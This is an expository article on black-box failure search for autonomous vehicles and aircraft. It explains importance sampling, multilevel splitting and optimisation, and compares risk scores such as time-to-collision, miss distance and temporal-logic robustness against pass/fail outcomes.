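# Black-box failure search with risk functions, and its limits when outcomes are only pass or fail

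## What black-box failure search is

Black-box failure search methods look for the conditions under which a system fails. A tester runs the system, usually in a simulator, observes the outcome, and uses it to choose what to try next. Much of the work concerns self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, though researchers now also apply these methods to robots and language models. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) collects the field's algorithms and gives its problems a common notation.

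Suppose a car is driving in its lane when another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. The car, with its driving software and brakes, is the *system under test*. The *disturbance* is whatever the tester may vary. Here it consists of the other vehicle's speed, the gap between the two vehicles, and the time-to-collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing), all measured when the other vehicle crosses the lane marking. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) built this test in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. They took 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars had recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan, kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing, and fitted probability distributions to them. The result is an *operating distribution*, a model of how often each disturbance occurs in real use. Most cut-ins in this distribution are harmless,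 and the dangerous ones, in which a short gap is closing fast, are far out in the tail.

Each simulated lane change produces a record of the gap over time. A *risk function* reduces that record to one number for how close the run came to failure. The smallest gap is a natural choice, with lower values being worse. The run fails if the number is at or below a *failure threshold*. With the threshold at zero, a failure is a crash. Zhao and colleagues also counted "conflicts", in which the car entered a zone reaching 30 feet back from the other vehicle's rear bumper, which amounts to using the same risk function with a higher threshold. The smallest gap is a *graded score* because it also distinguishes a run that missed a crash by two metres from one that missed by forty, whereas a *pass/fail outcome* records only "crash" or "no crash".

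Here $x$ is a disturbance, $f(x)$ is its probability density under the operating distribution, and $c(x)$ is the score of the run that $x$ produces. A run fails when $c(x) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Corso and colleagues hold the system and its environment fixed, so $x$ alone determines how a run goes. In longer tests, $x$ is a sequence with one disturbance per time step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

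### What the black box allows and forbids

The tester may pick any disturbance, run the system on it and look at the output, as often as the budget permits. The tester may not read the source code, inspect a neural network's weights, or compute how the output would change with a small change in the input. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or "too complex to explicitly reason about", so the term includes systems whose owners could inspect them but would learn nothing useful. A large neural network is the usual case. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, a 2026 paper on testing cars, robot arms and quadrupeds, gives the same reason, that modern autonomous systems are often too complex to model analytically.

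The black-box restriction applies to the system under test, but not always to its surroundings. Some methods read the simulator's state, such as the positions and speeds of every vehicle, and use it to guide the search. Others need almost no access to the simulator. An article from the Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled events only through the seed of its random-number generator. This setup suits a company that wants outside testing without showing how its product works.

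Formal verification represents the system as a mathematical model and reasons about every possible execution, so it can find a failure if one exists or prove that none does. However, methods that work on small networks do not scale to the large ones in actual use. Black-box search can show that a system can fail by finding one failing run, but it cannot prove that the system never fails, because it tests only finitely many disturbances and there are usually infinitely many. The two approaches can complement each other. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that shares several authors with the survey, teaches both.

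### Three tasks

What a tester wants from the search varies, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. *Falsification* asks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } c(x) \le \tau.$$

Failures are almost too easy to find in the cut-in scenario. The Ann Arbor data allow gaps down to ten centimetres, and a vehicle that swerves in at that distance and then brakes will be hit by nearly any vehicle behind it. The European Union rules for fully automated vehicles account for this by requiring an ordinary car closing at 40 km/h to avoid the collision only if the time-to-collision at the cut-in is above 1.18 seconds. A falsifier that ignores such limits can return failures that no engineer would bother to fix.

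*Most-likely failure analysis* brings in the operating distribution and asks for the failure that real traffic is most apt to produce:

$$x^\ast = \arg\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to } c(x) \le \tau.$$

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system would fail in real use:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathbf{1}\{c(x) \le \tau\}\big] = \int \mathbf{1}\{c(x) \le \tau\}\, f(x)\, dx,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other.

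Estimating the failure probability is the most demanding of the three tasks. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that it also accomplishes the other two, since it involves collecting many failures, from which the most likely is easy to pick out. The reverse does not hold, because falsifiers tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives this drawback as a reason to estimate probabilities instead. Zhao and colleagues also argue that worst-case testing is a poor way to compare two designs without the probability of the worst case.

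An estimate of $p$ is only as accurate as $f$, though. The cut-in figures describe lane changes by drivers around Ann Arbor, and the same car would have a different failure probability in a city with more aggressive traffic.

### Why random testing is slow

The obvious way to do all three tasks is *Monte Carlo testing*, which draws disturbances from the operating distribution, runs the system on each, and counts failures. It needs no risk function beyond the pass-or-fail result of each run, and its estimate of the failure probability is right on average, but it takes too many runs.

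Suppose each of $n$ independent runs fails with probability $p$. The observed share of failures then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing its standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error $e$:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2} \approx \frac{1}{p\,e^2}.$$

For a failure probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10 percent, $n$ is 100 million. About 100 of those runs would fail, and those failures would contain nearly all the information. This standard is lenient because $e$ is one standard deviation. To be within 10 percent of the truth with 95 percent confidence takes $1.96^2$ times as many runs, about 384 million. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) uses the same variance formula and places the breakdown of plain Monte Carlo at probabilities of about one in a million and below.

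A tester who sees no failures in $n$ runs can still put an upper bound on the failure probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, the highest failure probability compatible with the clean record at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. To bound $p$ at one in a million, the tester needs about three million runs without a failure.

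That is far fewer than 100 million, but a clean record gives only an upper limit on the failure probability, not an estimate, and it contains no failure for an engineer to study. It is also hard to obtain, because a system whose true failure probability is one in a million will get through three million runs without a failure only one time in twenty. A system has to be a good deal safer than the limit to pass regularly. The number of runs needed also depends on the choice of bound. Corso and colleagues illustrate the zero-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose result that does not take advantage of failures being rare. It would require about 1.8 trillion runs to establish a limit of one in a million at the same confidence.

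Measuring rare failures is even harder on real roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

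Simulation is faster, but not always fast enough. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million Monte Carlo runs of a simple intersection simulator over three weeks, or more than 400 runs a second. They produced between 1,017 and 1,892 failures in each of four scenarios. A simulator that took ten seconds a run would need about 32 years to complete 100 million runs on one machine. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Monte Carlo testing of a commercial self-driving truck found no failures, while two guided searches found some.

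### Importance sampling and the ideal proposal

The standard remedy is to stop drawing from the operating distribution. *Importance sampling* draws from a different one, the *proposal distribution* $q$, which produces dangerous cases more often, and then corrects for the distortion. The correction rests on multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ inside the integral:

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{c(x) \le \tau\}\, \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{c(x) \le \tau\}\, \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

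The tester draws $n$ disturbances from $q$, adds up the weights $f(x)/q(x)$ of those that cause failures, and divides the sum by $n$. This estimate is still right on average, as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $f$ can. The tester must also be able to compute $f(x)$, but according to *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), realistic test set-ups rarely come with such an explicit likelihood model.

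Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is "sudden", and the car crashes in 1 percent of sudden cut-ins and never in others. Then $p$ is one in a million. If a tester makes half of all simulated cut-ins sudden, sudden cut-ins become 5,000 times more frequent, so each crash counts for 1/5,000. Crashes now occur in one run out of 200, and $1/200 \times 1/5{,}000$ gives the same one in a million. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent takes about 20,000 runs, instead of the 100 million that Monte Carlo testing needs.

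Suppose now that half of the crash probability comes from ordinary cut-ins, through some fault the tester has not thought of. The proposal draws ordinary cut-ins half as often as they occur in real traffic, and 20,000 runs have about one chance in 200 of including such a crash. The tester therefore almost always reports half the true probability, and nothing in the data reveals the error. If such a crash does appear, its weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about a hundred times the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare language model outputs, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimator collapse even when the proposal produces many failures.

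There is a best possible proposal, and it has a simple form:

$$q^\ast(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{c(x) \le \tau\}\, f(x)}{p}.$$

This is the operating distribution restricted to the failures. Every draw from it fails and every weight equals $p$, so the estimate has zero variance and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build it directly, because the formula divides by $p$, the quantity being estimated, and the indicator requires knowing in advance which disturbances cause a failure, which a tester can learn from a black box only one run at a time. Drawing from $f$ and keeping only the failures does produce samples from $q^\ast$, but this is the same as Monte Carlo testing and takes $1/p$ runs per sample on average.

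Practical methods therefore approximate $q^\ast$ step by step. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly refitted their proposal to the simulated lane changes that had gone wrong. With the final version, they estimated the conflict rate to within 20 percent, at 80 percent confidence, in 364 runs, compared with about 5,900 for random testing. Their headline figure, an acceleration of 2,000 to 20,000 times, is larger because it compares miles driven, including the uneventful miles between lane changes that their method skips. The 364 runs also exclude the refitting, which took at least another thousand, so the net saving in runs was modest for conflicts, which happen in roughly 7 of every 1,000 of these lane changes. Crashes are about a thousand times rarer, and random testing would have needed about six million lane changes to estimate their rate.

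The formulas above use the score $c(x)$ only to test whether $c(x) \le \tau$, so a pass/fail outcome is enough to define the three tasks, weight the failures and write down the ideal proposal. But it gives less guidance for finding failures. If the first thousand runs all pass, a pass/fail tester has a thousand identical results, while a tester who recorded the smallest gap in each run can rank them and search near the worst ones. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that either detects a runway in an image or misses it. They concluded that several established rare-event methods could not work effectively on such a system because those methods use a real-valued output to narrow the search. However, the refitting rule of Zhao and colleagues used only the failed runs and ignored how close the others came to failing. This leaves open how much of these methods' efficiency depends on a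 graded score.

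## How danger is turned into a number

Traffic engineers devised most of the risk functions now used to test self-driving cars before such cars existed. They used them to study near misses between human drivers, because crashes at any one junction are too rare to provide much data in a reasonable time. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to General Motors, which popularised the study of "traffic conflicts" in 1968. The review covers many such measures, of which time-to-collision is the best known.

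### Time-to-collision

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. The gap between them is $d$, the rear car drives at speed $v_1$ and the front car at speed $v_2$. Time-to-collision (TTC) is then

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_1 - v_2} \quad \text{if } v_1 > v_2, \qquad \text{and } \infty \text{ otherwise.}$$

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed the time to collision (TTC) as the unit of a danger scale, so that observers could detect near misses objectively. If a car moving at 30 m/s is 25 m behind one moving at 20 m/s, TTC is 2.5 seconds. TTC is still the most used measure of its kind, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

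TTC changes from moment to moment, but a search needs one number for the whole run. Hayward argued for the lowest value, since that is when the two vehicles came closest to colliding. Hydén, another traffic researcher, preferred the value when one of the road users starts to brake or swerve, which he called Time-to-Accident. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, side with Hydén. By the time an observer knows the minimum, the crash has already been avoided, so the minimum describes how the encounter ended rather than a danger that could still have become a crash, as the value at the start of the evasive action does. They attribute the near-universal use of the minimum to convenience, because the smallest number in a list is easier to find than the start of an evasive action.

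For testing a driving system, though, the minimum has an advantage because it depends on how well the system responded. Time-to-Accident would give the same score to a car that brakes hard and one that starts braking at the same moment but too gently.

The minimum also doesn't measure how long the danger lasted. Suppose TTC dips to 1 second for an instant in one run and stays at 1.5 seconds for four seconds in another. The brief dip has the lower minimum, so it counts as worse. Two other summaries reverse the order. *Time exposed TTC* is the length of time that TTC spends below a target value, and *time integrated TTC* adds up how far below the target it is over that time. With a target of 2 seconds, the longer episode has an exposure of 4 seconds and an integrated value of 4 × 0.5 = 2, while both values are near zero for the dip. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say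 which summary is best in general, and that finding out would require collecting comparative data.

A more serious weakness is the forecast inside TTC. Hayward's version assumes that both road users will keep their present speed and heading. If the front car in the example brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car does not react, the gap closes faster and faster, and contact comes when

$$25 = 10\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6\,t^2, \qquad \text{so } t \approx 1.67 \text{ seconds.}$$

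A variant called *potential time to collision* includes this kind of braking, and *modified time to collision* accounts for the vehicles' accelerations. Now suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, 5 m apart. Their closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite, as it would be on an empty road. But the rear car is only a sixth of a second behind, and if the front car brakes at 6 m/s², they collide after 1.29 seconds, sooner than in the first example.

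Crossing traffic causes the same problem for a different reason. If a program treats each vehicle as a point, TTC is finite only when the program predicts that both points will be in the same place at the same instant. A car that misses another by a tenth of a second at a junction can therefore get an infinite TTC. Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections. Modelling the vehicles' real shapes helps. *Worst time to collision* takes the minimum over every path the two vehicles could follow, so it produces many alarms but misses few dangers. *Post-encroachment time*, another measure for crossing paths, is the interval between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it, and it needs no forecast.

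Johnsson and Laureshyn describe a more realistic forecast, which uses the recorded paths of other road users who made the same manoeuvre unhindered. Each pair of possible paths that leads to a collision has its own time to collision (TTC), and the method takes a weighted average of these values. This works only until someone takes evasive action, because the recorded road users did not have to. The researchers conclude that TTC values after that point, which often include the minimum, depend on unrealistic assumptions.

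### Distance and braking

The simplest alternative is the smallest gap, also called *miss distance*, which was the score in the cut-in example. Corso and colleagues call it a common choice for collision avoidance. It needs no forecast and is always finite, so it registers the tailgating car and the near miss at the junction. However, it does not account for speed. A car 10 m from a wall and approaching it at 30 m/s is about to crash, but it scores as safer than two cars 1.5 m apart in neighbouring motorway lanes, which are usually in no danger.

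*Required deceleration* is the constant braking that the rear car would need to avoid a collision. When the front car holds its speed, the rear car has to lose the closing speed within the gap:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v_1 - v_2)^2}{2d}.$$

In the first example this is $10^2 / (2 \times 25) = 2$ m/s². If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after about 33 m. The rear car then has 58 m to stop from 30 m/s, so it must brake at about 7.7 m/s². The required braking grows with danger, so a tester who wants low scores to mean danger puts a minus sign in front of it.

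Required deceleration can distinguish situations that have the same TTC. Doubling both the gap and the closing speed leaves TTC at 2.5 seconds but doubles the braking needed. The table compares three situations. Its last column assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car does not react.

| Situation | TTC | Gap | Required deceleration | Time to contact if the front car brakes |
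|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m gap, speeds 30 and 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 25 m | 2 m/s² | 1.67 s |
| 50 m gap, speeds 30 and 10 m/s | 2.5 s | 50 m | 4 m/s² | 1.94 s |
| 5 m gap, both at 30 m/s | infinite | 5 m | 0 | 1.29 s |

Required deceleration ranks the tailgating car as the safest of the three and the car with the 50 m gap as the one in the most danger. Distance ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Neither ranking is wrong, because required deceleration measures the danger if everyone carries on as they are, while distance happens to agree here with the danger if the car in front does something unexpected.

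Testers can also compare braking figures with what the car can do. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.2 for ice. Multiplying by gravity gives a maximum deceleration of about 7.8 m/s² on dry asphalt and just under 2 m/s² on ice. The first example needs 2 m/s², so braking is routine on dry asphalt but already slightly too late on ice, although TTC is 2.5 seconds on both surfaces. *Time to brake* expresses the same comparison as the time left before the driver must brake fully, which is about 1.9 seconds on dry asphalt.

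Since each measure leaves something out, some testers combine several. *SafePlanner* (2026), a tool for testing the planning software of self-driving cars, guides its search with a weighted sum of the average distance to other vehicles, the distance from the centre of the lane, and the difference between the car's heading and the lane's. The average is a questionable choice, because a car that stays 50 m from all traffic for most of a run and then hits something can have a higher average distance than one that follows a truck safely at 20 m. The weights are also a matter of judgement, because the sum adds metres to degrees.

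### Scores from formal rules

Many safety requirements involve more than one quantity or depend on the order of events. Engineers can write them in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about how quantities change over time. For any such rule, *temporal-logic robustness* is a score that measures by how much a run satisfied or violated it.

Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Breaking this rule counts as a "near mid-air collision". If $h$ is the horizontal separation and $v$ the vertical one, the two margins are $h - 500$ and $v - 100$. The aircraft are safe as long as either margin is positive, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two. The rule has to hold throughout the run, so the score of the run is the smallest value over time:

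$$\rho = \min_t \; \max\big(h(t) - 500,\; v(t) - 100\big).$$

Suppose the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, then 800 and 60, then 400 and 180. The scores at these three moments are 1,500, 300 and 80. The run passes with a robustness of 80, the lowest score, because at the third moment only the vertical separation kept the aircraft safe, with 80 feet to spare. If they had been 450 and 70 feet apart at any point, the score there would have been −30, the larger of −50 and −30, meaning that 30 more feet of vertical separation would have prevented the violation.

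The same method works for any rule in the language. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum, "always" a minimum over time, "eventually" a maximum over time, and "not" a change of sign. A positive result means the run kept the rule, and a negative result means the run broke it. A result of exactly zero can mean either, so the tester has to decide how to count such runs.

However, the minimum and maximum each keep one number and discard the rest. When the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 4,500 whether they are at the same altitude or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Trying different climbs and descents gives the same score every time, so the score can't guide the search on altitude. Horizontal distances run to thousands of feet and vertical ones to hundreds, so the horizontal margin usually determines the score until the aircraft are close.

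Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe the *scale problem* in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, using the rule that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin can be in the thousands and the speed margin is in the tens, so the speed rarely affects the score. Rewriting the rule in revolutions per hour does not change which runs pass or fail, but it multiplies the engine margin by 60, which makes the imbalance worse and can determine whether a search finds a failure.

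One remedy is to rescale every quantity to a common range, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the ranges in advance. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Their program treats choosing among the parts of the rule as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like choosing which slot machine to play. In each round it picks one part, such as the engine speed, and searches for inputs that lower that margin alone. It favours the part whose margin has fallen most relative to its own earlier values, while still trying the rest from time to time. Because the program compares each margin only with itself, it performed almost identically in their experiments when they changed the units. It also did better than Breach, a standard falsification tool, on benchmarks where scale caused little trouble.

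Other researchers keep a single score but change how it combines the margins. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, use *valued Booleans*. Each is a pair consisting of a true-or-false verdict and a non-negative number for how firmly it holds. Ordinary logic determines the verdict, so the tester can change the rule for the number without affecting which runs fail. For "and", when both parts hold with margins $x$ and $y$, their additive version replaces the minimum with

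$$\frac{1}{1/x + 1/y},$$

the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. With margins of 10 and 1,000 the result is 9.9, and if the larger margin falls to 100 it drops to 9.1. The minimum would stay at 10. The smaller margin still has the most influence, but a change in either one alters the score.

For "or", the additive version adds the two margins when both parts hold. In the aircraft example, a change of altitude affects the score as long as the aircraft have enough separation in both directions. It has no effect once they are within 100 feet vertically, because then only the horizontal margin counts. Addition also doesn't fix the scale problem, since 4,500 plus 200 is still mostly horizontal distance. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection.

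The additive rule can also go wrong when it combines readings over time. Take ten-second runs with one reading per second. A margin of 3 for nine seconds and 1 for one second gives a score of $1/(9/3 + 1/1) = 0.25$. If the margin drops to 1 for a second reading, the score falls to 0.21, which is sensible, whereas the minimum would stay at 1. But a margin of 10 for nine seconds followed by 0.5 for one second scores 0.34. The additive rule ranks this run as the safest because its margin was large for the first nine seconds, even though it came closer to failure than the other two.

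Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, propose averages instead, after scaling all quantities to between −1 and 1. For "and", they score a run that keeps the rule by adding 1 to each margin, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1. The score still has the correct sign, which some earlier attempts to smooth out the minimum and maximum did not preserve. However, it jumps at the point of failure, so a run on the verge of failing can score well above zero. For example, margins of 0.01 and 0.5 give a score of 0.23, but the score drops straight to zero when the smaller margin reaches zero.

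### Learned risk functions

All of these scores depend on someone choosing a formula, but a tester can also let past runs determine the formula. Moss (2021) did this in *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Stanford course project, for a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle on a three-lane motorway. An adversary trained by trial and error chose the disturbances, which were errors in the car's position readings. Its reward depended on the miss distance and on how likely the errors were.

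At the end of each run, Moss recorded the distance between the vehicles, how fast it was shrinking, and whether they had collided. He then fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the collisions and another to the remaining runs. For any new pair of distance and closing rate, the difference between its fit to the two distributions gives a graded score. In a second search, he added this score to the adversary's reward. The share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 14 percent to 64 percent. With smaller sensor errors, which made collisions rare, it rose from 0.4 percent to 13 percent, though the results varied widely between repetitions and the model was fitted to only three collisions.

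It is less clear that the grading was responsible. Moss also tried a classifier that outputs only +1 for a predicted collision and −1 otherwise. It reached the same 64 and 13 percent after he multiplied its output by 10,000, a factor he found by trying several. The models classified nearly every run correctly because the measurements came from the end of the run, when the distance already makes a collision obvious. They may have helped mainly by greatly increasing the reward for a collision. The graded version did have the practical advantage of working without such a factor.

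A learned risk function can also be misleading outside its training data. Data on collisions with a stopped vehicle contain no information about what precedes a collision at a junction, so a search that relies on a function trained only on those collisions will tend to find more of the same kind.

### What a good score needs

First, the score must cross the threshold exactly when the run fails, which is easy to get wrong. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) formally separates the functions that score a run from the "oracle", which takes those scores and returns pass or fail. Under this definition, the oracle can't detect a failure that doesn't affect the scores.

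Awasthi and colleagues found a type of failure that their risk score missed. They tested a motion planner that overtakes slower traffic on a two-lane road, and scored each run by how far the car strayed sideways, with 3.5 m counting as off the road. But when the planner failed to find a valid path, the simulated car didn't move, so the score stayed at its starting position of 1.75 m, well below the limit. In a grid of 1,331 test cases, 56 ended off the road and 52 had no valid path.

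They then searched for both kinds of failure with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next run. With the sideways distance as the score and a greedy rule for choosing runs, 5 of 10 searches missed at least one kind within 150 runs. With a yes/no score for whether the planner found a path, 2 of 10 did. A rule that explored more widely found both kinds every time with either score. In a larger test with six variables instead of three, the sideways distance led quickly to off-road failures, but one search needed 472 runs to find a case with no valid path. Alternating between the two scores found such cases much faster. When a score omits a type of failure, adding a second score, even a crude one, may therefore be the better remedy.

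A good score must also rank the runs that did not fail, but there is no obvious standard for a correct ranking. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes that a test case is more critical when fewer ways of driving remain safe in it. By this standard, the same 25 m gap is more critical on ice than on a dry road, because gentle braking no longer suffices. Nobody can list every way of driving, so in practice testers use measures such as TTC. Westhofen and colleagues ask for *validity*, meaning that the score reflects the actual probability and severity of an accident, and *reliability*, meaning that a slight change in the danger does not cause a large change in the score. Only crash records can show whether low TTC on real roads goes with more crashes. A search needs only that runs with lower scores tend to be closer to failures in the space of disturbances. The choice of score still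 affects which failures the search finds, because a search that follows TTC favours the kinds of crash for which TTC is finite.

Even a valid score is of little use where it is flat, as it is when TTC is infinite and can be when a rule is built from yes/no signals. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017), in *Causality-Aided Falsification*, give a small program that shows how a flat stretch can also arise from the system itself. The program reads a series of numbers between −1 and 1. It adds one to a counter whenever a number lies within 0.2 of zero, and otherwise resets the counter to zero. With six numbers, a failure means that the counter reaches six, which happens for about one random series in 15,625. The score is how far the final count falls short of six. If the last number resets the counter, the score is the same whatever the first five were, so it can't guide a search toward better ones.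 Akazaki and colleagues add rules about the counter at earlier steps, which reward a good start even when the series ends badly. Adding these rules requires either knowing enough about the system to write them or being able to derive them from the original rule.

A graded score that leads the search away from failures is worse than one that only records pass or fail. Eddeland and colleagues built a deliberately difficult system with two inputs between 0 and 1, which fails only when both are above a set level. Among passing inputs, a graded score is lowest, at 4, when both inputs are zero, and it rises as they grow. A search that minimizes this score therefore moves toward the corner opposite the failures. On this system, searches using a score with only two values, 100 for a pass and −100 for a failure, found failures more easily than searches using either of the graded scores.

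On more realistic systems, the two-valued score usually did worse, although it matched one of the graded scores on several requirements. The additive rule was clearly better for four requirements on an automatic transmission, while the minimum and maximum were clearly better for two others and for two requirements on a fuel controller. The best choice depends on both the system and the requirement, and a tester with a black box cannot tell in advance which it will be. Eddeland and colleagues therefore urge other researchers to include the two-valued score as a baseline, which they say earlier work had overlooked.

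## How a graded score guides the search

Some search algorithms use only the ranking of runs by danger, while others use the size of the differences between their scores. Converting a score from metres to feet or taking its logarithm changes the differences but not the ranking, so testers need to choose the scale more carefully for algorithms that use differences.

### Direct optimisation

The most direct approach is to look for the disturbance with the lowest score, using only the scores of earlier runs.

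*Simulated annealing* starts from one disturbance $x$ and makes a small random change to get $x'$. The tester runs the system on $x'$ and stops if it fails. If the run passes with a lower score, $x'$ replaces $x$. If its score is higher, $x'$ still replaces $x$ with probability

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,[c(x') - c(x)]\big).$$

Suppose that the smallest gap in a cut-in was 12 m and the change raises it to 14 m. With $\beta = 0.1$, the search accepts this step in the wrong direction 82 percent of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ about once in 22,000 tries. The tester starts with a low $\beta$ and raises it, so the search often accepts worse scores at first and later accepts almost none. Accepting worse scores early on lets it leave a *local minimum*, a disturbance that is more dangerous than its neighbours but does not cause a failure. Because the formula uses the difference between two scores, a $\beta$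 that suits metres is too high for the same score in feet.

Many disturbances also have limits, such as a top speed for the other vehicle, and a random change can exceed them. Corso and colleagues describe a method called hit-and-run that keeps each change within the limits. It picks a random direction, calculates how far the disturbance can move that way before reaching a limit, and draws a step from that range.

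*Evolutionary algorithms* keep a population of disturbances. The tester runs the system on all of them, gives those with low scores a better chance of becoming parents, and forms the next generation by combining parents and adding random changes. When a disturbance is a sequence, the algorithm can join the start of one parent to the end of another. This can combine an early manoeuvre that brought two vehicles close with a late one that blocked the way out. The score is used only to choose parents, so its units don't matter if the tester selects them by rank. One variant evolves short temporal-logic rules about disturbances instead of single disturbances, and scores each rule by the average score of the runs that satisfy it. A successful rule describes a group of failures in a form that an engineer can read.

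*Bayesian optimisation* makes the fullest use of the scores by fitting a statistical model to them. This surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, gives any untried disturbance $x$ a predicted score $m(x)$ and an uncertainty $s(x)$, which grows with the distance from past runs. One common rule is to run the disturbance with the lowest value of $m(x) - \kappa\, s(x)$ next. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 5 m, give or take 1 m, for one disturbance and 8 m, give or take 3 m, for another. With $\kappa = 0$ the search runs the first, but with $\kappa = 2$ the values are 3 and 2, so it runs the second, whose predicted score is less certain. Fitting the model and choosing the next run take computing time, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

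These methods return the worst case they can find, which may be very unlikely. A tester who wants the most likely failure can change the score to

$$c'(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } c(x) > \tau, \\ -f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

When $\tau$ is zero, every failure scores lower than every pass, and more likely failures score lower than less likely ones. The risk function guides the search until it finds a failure and has no influence after that.

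All three methods treat a long test as a single point with one coordinate for each disturbance at each time step. Gaussian processes work poorly with many coordinates or many past runs, so researchers have fitted small local models in promising regions or searched a random low-dimensional slice of the space.

### Multilevel splitting

An optimiser can find a failure but does not estimate how often failures occur. *Multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, does both by turning one rare event into a series of common ones. The tester sets thresholds $\tau_1 > \tau_2 > \dots > \tau_K = \tau$, each harder to reach than the one before, and multiplies the chances of getting from one to the next:

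$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(c(x) \le \tau_k \,\big|\, c(x) \le \tau_{k-1}\big), \qquad \tau_0 = \infty.$$

In a simple example, the disturbance $x$ is a single number with a standard normal distribution, such as a sensor error measured in standard deviations. The system fails when $x$ exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. The score is $4.75 - x$, so it reaches zero at failure. An error exceeds 1.28 one time in ten. A tenth of those errors exceed 2.33, and a tenth of the remaining errors pass each further threshold, at 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, so the six steps multiply to one in a million.

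The tester begins with 1,000 draws from the operating distribution, about 100 of which score above 1.28. The tester discards the rest and copies these 100 until there are 1,000 again. Since the copies are identical, each one then takes a random walk. At every step the algorithm proposes a small change to $x$, accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the operating distribution, and runs the system. If the new score is not above the current threshold, the walk stays where it was. After enough steps the 1,000 disturbances are spread over the part of the operating distribution beyond 1.28, and about 100 of them exceed 2.33. The tester raises the threshold to 2.33 and repeats the process until the threshold reaches 4.75.

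Each level estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 runs, so the variance formula for Monte Carlo testing applies to each. If the levels are independent, their squared relative errors add up:

$$e^2 \approx 6 \times \frac{1 - 0.1}{0.1 \times 1000} = 0.054, \qquad \text{so } e \approx 23\%.$$

That takes 6,000 runs. Monte Carlo testing needs $1/(10^{-6} \times 0.054)$, or about 18 million, for the same relative error.

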